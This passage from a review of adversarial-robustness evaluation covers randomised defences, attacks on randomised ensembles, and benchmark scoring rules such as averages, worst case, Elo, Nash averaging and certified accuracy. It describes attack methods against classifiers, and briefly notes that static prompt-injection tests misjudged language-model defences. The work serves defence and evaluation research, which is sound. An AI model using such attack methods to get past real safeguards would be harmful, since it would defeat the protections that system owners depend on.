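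$$R(\text{mixture})=\text{average risk of its members}-\text{average gap}.$$

In Meunier's example, the members have an average risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 for class −1 inputs, because each change fools only one member, and 0 for class +1 inputs, because one change fools both. The average gap is 1/4, so the mixture's risk is again 3/4. If every change that fools one member also fools the others, the gap is zero and the mixture can't beat its best member.

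Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show how to turn any mixture of binary classifiers into a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. The new classifier outputs +1 wherever the mixture's probability of outputting +1 exceeds some threshold. If the mixture contains finitely many classifiers, its risk equals the average risk of the new classifier over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so at least one threshold gives a risk no higher than the mixture's.

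For the coin toss between f₁ and f₂, any threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers +1 at both −1 and 1 and has risk 1. Any higher threshold gives the classifier that always answers −1, which has risk 1/2. The average risk is 3/4, and the better classifier beats the coin toss. But that classifier is neither f₁ nor f₂, so a defender who can train only certain kinds of classifier may still gain by mixing.

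With three classes, mixing can help even if the defender may use any classifier. Suppose three inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9, and an ℓ2 attacker has a budget of 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared point a single label, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that guesses at random between the two possible classes at each shared point has a risk of 1/2.

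*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions the data must meet for mixing to help, and constructs datasets on which mixing greatly reduces the lowest possible risk. The data consist of separate points, as in the triangle, so the results don't show how much mixing would help on photographs.

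Defenders can sometimes keep the benefit of randomness while always giving the same answer to the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes fixing several random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from. A vote works well when most draws give the right answer, so it would not preserve the advantage in the triangle, where the right answer has a probability of only one half.

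### Imperfect attackers and hidden defences

These results assume that the attacker finds the best response. Real attackers only approximate it, so measured worst-case scores can rank defences differently from their true scores. For example, tests with static prompt injections gave misleading scores for several language-model defences. Pinot's mixture is another example.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the PGD attack on this mixture was too weak, although Pinot and colleagues had adapted it to the defence. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss over both networks. Because the probabilities were known, it could compute that average exactly, whereas EOT has to estimate it for most random defences. But the average gradient can point between two directions that would each work, so the attack finds neither.

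Suppose a defence uses two linear classifiers, each half the time. One errs if the attacker moves the input more than 0.9 to the right, and the other errs if the attacker moves it more than 0.9 upwards. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both, so the true accuracy on this input is 50%. PGD on the average loss moves the input diagonally, by about 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither classifier, so the measured accuracy is 100%. The two classifiers are in a matching penny configuration, which makes a mixture useful but can also make it look better than it is.

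Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that goes through the mixture's classifiers one at a time. It adjusts the change to the input to fool each one, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the mixture's robust accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained network on all five architectures they show. This reverses Pinot's experimental ranking but doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes an exact best response and the trained network only approximates one.

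In deployment, the attacker may not see the whole defence. Suppose the defender in Meunier's example secretly picks f₁ or f₂ once and keeps it. An attacker who has to guess the choice causes an average error rate of 3/4, the same as against the coin toss. If the attacker can learn the choice through queries, the rate rises to 1. Secrecy also helped MELON in Nasr's tests, though the search still succeeded most of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence.

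A fresh coin toss for each input can't leak in this way, but it is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Adversarial risk is defined for one attempt per input. If the attacker may submit the same altered input repeatedly and needs only one error, a change that works half the time succeeds within five attempts 97% of the time. The risk of the coin toss then rises from 75% to 98%, while the risk of always answering −1 stays at 50%.

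## Ways to turn a table of results into a ranking

Evaluators could rank any set of defences by adversarial risk, but nobody can compute it exactly for large networks. They have a table of measured scores instead, and each rule for reducing a row or column to one number depends on different assumptions about the opponents.

### Averages over attacks

In 2019, Xiang Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and used it to test 16 attacks and 13 defences. They built adversarial examples on an undefended model, tested each defence on them, and averaged its results over the attacks. On CIFAR-10, NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the best average.

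In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) objected that attacks aimed at the defences themselves give the opposite result, with NAT less accurate than Mądry's adversarial training under every norm. Averaging may not be the only cause of the error, because DEEPSEC's attacks never used the defended models' gradients, and its version of Mądry's method had a small network and 20 epochs of training instead of 83. Carlini doesn't separate these effects, so it is unclear how much of the misranking came from averaging.

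DEEPSEC also averaged over norms, so its scores don't correspond to anything a real attacker would do. By Carlini's account, a score of 60% means that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%, and then picked a random attack for that norm.

DEEPSEC's success rates for different attacks are not directly comparable, because it tested each attack only on the examples that had fooled the undefended model. That left 134 images for LLC, a one-step attack, and all 1,000 for ILLC, its stronger iterative version. Against Mądry's defence, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC only 16.3%, but LLC fooled the defence on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

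Ling's team replied to some of these criticisms in a 2019 GitHub discussion titled *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*. They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but argued that relative security matters in practice. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither withstands every attack. Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy can also show relative security, since it is about 45% for Mądry's model on CIFAR-10 and 9% for another defence, PixelDefend.

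The Windows example supports an average weighted by how often each attack occurs in practice. DEEPSEC's weights instead reflect the choice of which attacks to include.

In a second discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Ling's team pointed out that their paper assumes an attacker unaware of the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best. This limits worst-case scores, but it doesn't make transferred examples a good substitute. Carlini accepted that the results were useful as a test of transfer, but wanted the paper to label them that way throughout, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

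### One budget or a whole curve

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, argued that accuracy at a single perturbation budget is not enough for a ranking. They tested 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and drew two curves for each pair. One shows how accuracy changes as the budget grows, and the other as the attacker uses more steps or queries. The second curve can distinguish two defences that both end at zero accuracy if one reaches it after 10 steps and the other after 100.

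The order of defences changed with the perturbation budget. Under full-access ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, beat PGD-based adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. This reversal happens only well above the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.03).

Changing the attack had a larger effect. These are accuracies in percent for some of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255:

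| Attack | Attacker's access | Undefended | PGD training | TRADES | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | full | 0.0 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 23.5 | 12.2 |
| DIM | surrogate | 73.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 60.2 | 73.4 |
| NES | queries | 0.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 79.7 | 12.1 |
| NATTACK | queries | 0.0 | 48.6 | 55.8 | 48.6 | 2.4 |

The defence RSE adds random noise inside the network. It leads under NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which makes the estimates useless. But RSE falls behind another defence, TRADES, under NATTACK, which also queries the model but doesn't estimate the gradient.

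The DIM row looks odd because the undefended network does better than both adversarially trained ones. Dong's team built these examples on a robust surrogate, either TRADES or, when TRADES was the target, the PGD-trained model. Fenaux and colleagues later found that robust surrogates are a poor choice for attacking undefended targets.

Even with one attack, two common summaries can rank defences differently. Under DIM, ADP has the highest accuracy at 8/255, but the median change needed to make it misclassify an image is only 0.051, compared with 0.063 for TRADES. ADP is more accurate on unaltered images but loses accuracy faster as the changes grow, so the two accuracy curves cross somewhere between the two measurements.

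Curves make such crossings visible, but they produce a ranking only when one curve stays above the other. Otherwise, someone has to decide which budgets matter. AttackBench scores attacks by the area under the curve, which gives every budget in its range equal weight. Curves also don't make up for a weak attack. Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings on every model, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that a few of the resulting scores were higher than those the defences' creators had reported.

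### The worst case over a fixed group

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to rank defences by worst-case accuracy. Each leaderboard fixes a dataset, a norm and a perturbation budget, such as CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255. The team runs AutoAttack on every model, and the score is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

This rule assumes that at least one of the four attacks comes close to the best possible attack on every model. To make that more plausible, RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

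- models whose gradients are mostly zero, for instance because they round their inputs;
- models that use randomness;
- models that run an optimisation loop on each input, which makes backpropagation difficult or very expensive.

The second rule excludes DiffPure and most other diffusion purifiers. The top model on RobustBench therefore ranks first only among deterministic models with usable gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appears. Provably robust models are eligible, according to the FAQ for the RobustBench software.

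AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. Xiao's model, which disrupts gradients, had a published accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not normally beat attacks that do. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. Croce's team then runs adaptive attacks on the flagged model and invites others to do the same. If any outside attack leaves lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure in a separate column.

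The extra column is unfair in a different way, because some defences attract more attackers than others. By 2021, researchers had attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 model so often that the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A new entry may have faced only AutoAttack, so its score has had less chance to fall. Designers can also fit a defence to a test they know in advance, which is one reason Croce and colleagues ask for adaptive evaluations.

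The RobustBench website still used AutoAttack as its standard test in April 2025, and researchers, including Scionis and colleagues, continued to rank defences with it in 2026.

Independent testing also protects a ranking from programming errors. The creators of a defence called Sabre claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, which would have put it far ahead of the leaders. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced this result to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Its creators then added a new component, but that version had a second bug, and correcting another line reduced accuracy to below the baseline. Taking the minimum over many attacks does not help if the same bug disables all of them.

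### Tournaments

A contest can replace the fixed group of attacks with whatever people submit. Wieland Brendel and others ran one, the Adversarial Vision Challenge, at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. Participants submitted models and attacks for small photographs in 200 classes. The organisers scored a model by the size of the ℓ2 change needed to fool it, using the smallest change that any of the five best submitted attacks found for each image, and then taking the median over images:

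$$\text{score}(M)=\operatorname*{median}_{x}\;\min_{a\in\text{top five}}d_a(x,M).$$

One method scores attacks by the median size of the changes they need against the five best models. The contest that Kurakin and colleagues described instead added up results over all opponents. Under the first method, weak entries cannot affect the scores because only the top five opponents count, and a model's good results against other attacks cannot make up for a serious weakness to one.

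The scores still depended on which attacks entered. Suppose the five leading attacks need changes of size 1.0 to fool a model, while a sixth attack, designed for models of that type, needs only 0.2. The sixth attack does badly on other models, so it stays out of the top five and the model keeps its score of 1.0. If one of the five leading attacks had not entered, the sixth would have moved up and the model's score would have fallen to 0.2. Scores from such a contest can be compared within a round, but not between rounds with different entrants.

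Croce and colleagues mention another limitation of contests. They have a deadline, so they can only identify the best defence of that moment.

### Elo ratings and Nash averages

Chess organisations face a similar problem, since players meet different opponents. The Elo system gives each player a rating R and predicts that player i will beat player j with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

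One can give attacks and defences Elo ratings by treating each attempt on an input as a game, which the defence wins if it classifies the input correctly. Every 400 points of difference in rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a defence rated 1,600 should win 91% of its games against an attack rated 1,200.

Elo is useful when the table has gaps, because it takes the strength of each opponent into account. It helps much less when every defence has faced every attack equally often. The best-fitting ratings make each player's expected number of wins equal to the actual number, so Elo ranks the defences in the same order as their averages. In that case, adding copies of an attack can change the Elo ranking, just as it can change the ranking by averages.

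Elo also assumes that a single scale can describe every attack and defence, as the capability curve of Panfilov and colleagues does. In the invented table of three attacks that beat each other in a cycle, Elo would rate all three equally and predict a 40% success rate in every cell, but the table's values range from 20% to 60%.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a different score, Nash averaging, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They treat the table as a zero-sum game in which one side picks a row and the other a column, and find a mixed equilibrium. A defence's Nash average is its expected accuracy against the attacker's equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.

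In the next invented table, A and B are strong attacks and W is a weak one. Accuracies are in percent, and the column "Average, W three times" gives the average after adding two extra copies of W.

| Defence | A | B | W | Average | Average, W three times | Nash average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 56.7 | 62 | 48 | 40 |
| D2 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 53.3 | 58 | 48 | 45 |
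| D3 | 40 | 30 | 95 | 55.0 | 71 | 34 | 30 |

D3 is good only against W. Adding two more copies of W moves D3 from second to first by average score, with a lead of 9 points, but doesn't change the Nash averages. A leaves all three defences with lower accuracy than W does, so the equilibrium attacker never uses W, however many copies there are. The attacker uses A 40% of the time and B 60%, which gives D1 a Nash average of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. Copying A wouldn't change the Nash averages either, because the copies would share its 40%.

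Ties like the one between D1 and D2 are common among the leading defences, because every defence that the equilibrium defender uses has the same Nash average. The worst case separates D1 and D2 and, like the Nash average, isn't affected by copies. It measures a defence against an attacker who picks the best attack after seeing the defence, whereas the Nash average measures it against one who must choose a mix of attacks beforehand.

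New entrants can still change a Nash ranking. Suppose we add a fourth defence with accuracies of 90% under A, 35% under B and 95% under W. The attacker now does better to use A only 25% of the time. D2's Nash average rises to 48.75 and D1's falls to 45, which breaks their tie, although their own accuracies haven't changed. Adding a defence never changes the worst-case scores of the others.

### Proof instead of attack

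All these scores depend on the attacks in the table. Certified robustness replaces the attacks with a proof that no change smaller than some radius can alter the model's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe several ways to get such a proof. One family of methods tracks how far a bounded change could spread through each layer, which is slow for large networks and limits their design. Randomised smoothing works with almost any network:

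1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and classify each copy.
2. Give the most common label as the answer.
3. Work out a lower confidence limit, p₀, for the probability of that label, and an upper limit, p₁, for the probability of the runner-up.
4. Compute the radius within which the answer can't change, under the ℓ2 norm:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right).$$

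Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same. But if the extra noise makes the model's predictions less consistent and changes the limits to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius falls to 0.26.

The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It doesn't depend on the attacker's method, skill or computing power, and no future attack can lower it, though smoothing leaves a small chance of error because it relies on samples. The score still depends on the dataset, the norm and the radius. For example, a certificate for small ℓ2 changes usually doesn't cover rotations. A model with little noise may rank first at small radii and last at large ones, so certified accuracy curves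 can cross, as Dong's do.

Certified scores also depend on how many noisy copies of each input the evaluator tests. If every copy gets the same label, the evaluator can prove a radius of at most 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence with 1,000 copies, and up to 3.81σ with 100,000. Testing too few copies makes a model look less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack makes it look more robust. Croce and colleagues leave certified scores out of RobustBench because these scores often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind. A ranking by certified accuracy therefore partly reflects how well each model suits the available proofs.

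Proofs and attacks are more informative together, because a defence's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. If defence D1 has a certified accuracy of 55% and an attack has already reduced D2's accuracy to 50%, on the same inputs and with the same norm and radius, then D1 is more robust than D2 and no new attack can reverse the order. If D1's certified accuracy were 45%, these scores would not show which defence is more robust.

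Cullen and colleagues doubt that certificates provide much security in use. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer won't change, but not that it is correct. A model that always gives the same answer gets a certificate for every input, and an input that an attacker has already altered can get one too. An attacker who sees the certificates can also use them to narrow the search for adversarial examples. The first two objections apply much less to a benchmark, where the evaluator knows the correct labels and starts from unaltered inputs. Certified accuracy can therefore be a sound score even though a certificate on a live input doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with that input.

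### Different standards for attacks and defences

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that researchers judge defences more strictly than attacks. An attack can count as a success after breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across models and datasets, and against adaptive attackers, without making the model much less useful. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model's gradients often work best when each gradient comes from a single training example, but defences must also work in more realistic settings.

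Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers was 2.1 to 1 in security venues and 1.12 to 1 in AI venues. These counts don't measure how strictly reviewers judge either kind of paper, and they depend on the topics of the reviews. One review of attacks without full access cited over 34 attack papers for every defence paper. The evidence for unequal standards comes mainly from the reviews' own criticisms, for example that attack papers have weak controls.

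Some of the difference is logical, because one working attack is enough to prove a model vulnerable, while a claim of robustness covers every attack that the threat model allows. But this justifies a lower standard only for the claim that an attack breaks a particular model. To claim that one attack is generally stronger than another, a paper has to compare them on many defences, with equal computation and suitable settings for both. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks on only two well-known robust models per dataset, and warn that some attacks may already overfit to those models.

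Dong and colleagues found that the newer surrogate attacks MIM and DIM were no better than the older BIM on CIFAR-10, but clearly better on ImageNet. They suggest that BIM overfits the surrogate when images are larger. However, they also used a robust surrogate on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary one on ImageNet, which could explain some of the difference. Testing only one of these settings could have led to either conclusion about the newer attacks, depending on which was chosen.

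### What a result must state

Two results are comparable only if each comes with the attacker's goal, access, norm and budget, the dataset, and the number of inputs. Evaluators must also specify whether the success rate includes inputs that the model already got wrong, and whether it leaves out any others, as DEEPSEC's did. For each attack, they should report the implementation, the settings and how they were chosen, the number of steps, queries and restarts, and any changes made for the particular defence.

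A ranking should also include how much the score varies between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of FGSM 16 times, the success rate had a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs of that attack would differ by nearly 8 points on average, enough to reverse many close rankings.

Each scoring rule needs some further information:

| Score | What else to state |
|---|---|
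| Average | the weight of each attack, and the reason for it |
| Accuracy at one budget | accuracy at smaller and larger budgets |
| Worst case | every attack tried, and whether the minimum is per input |
| Tournament, Elo or Nash average | all the entrants, and the date |
| Certified accuracy | the radius, type of proof and confidence level, plus the noise and number of samples for smoothing |

Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute over scoring rules by publishing the outcome of every attack on every input. Others can then compute whichever score suits the attacker they are concerned about, and add a new attack without rerunning the old ones.
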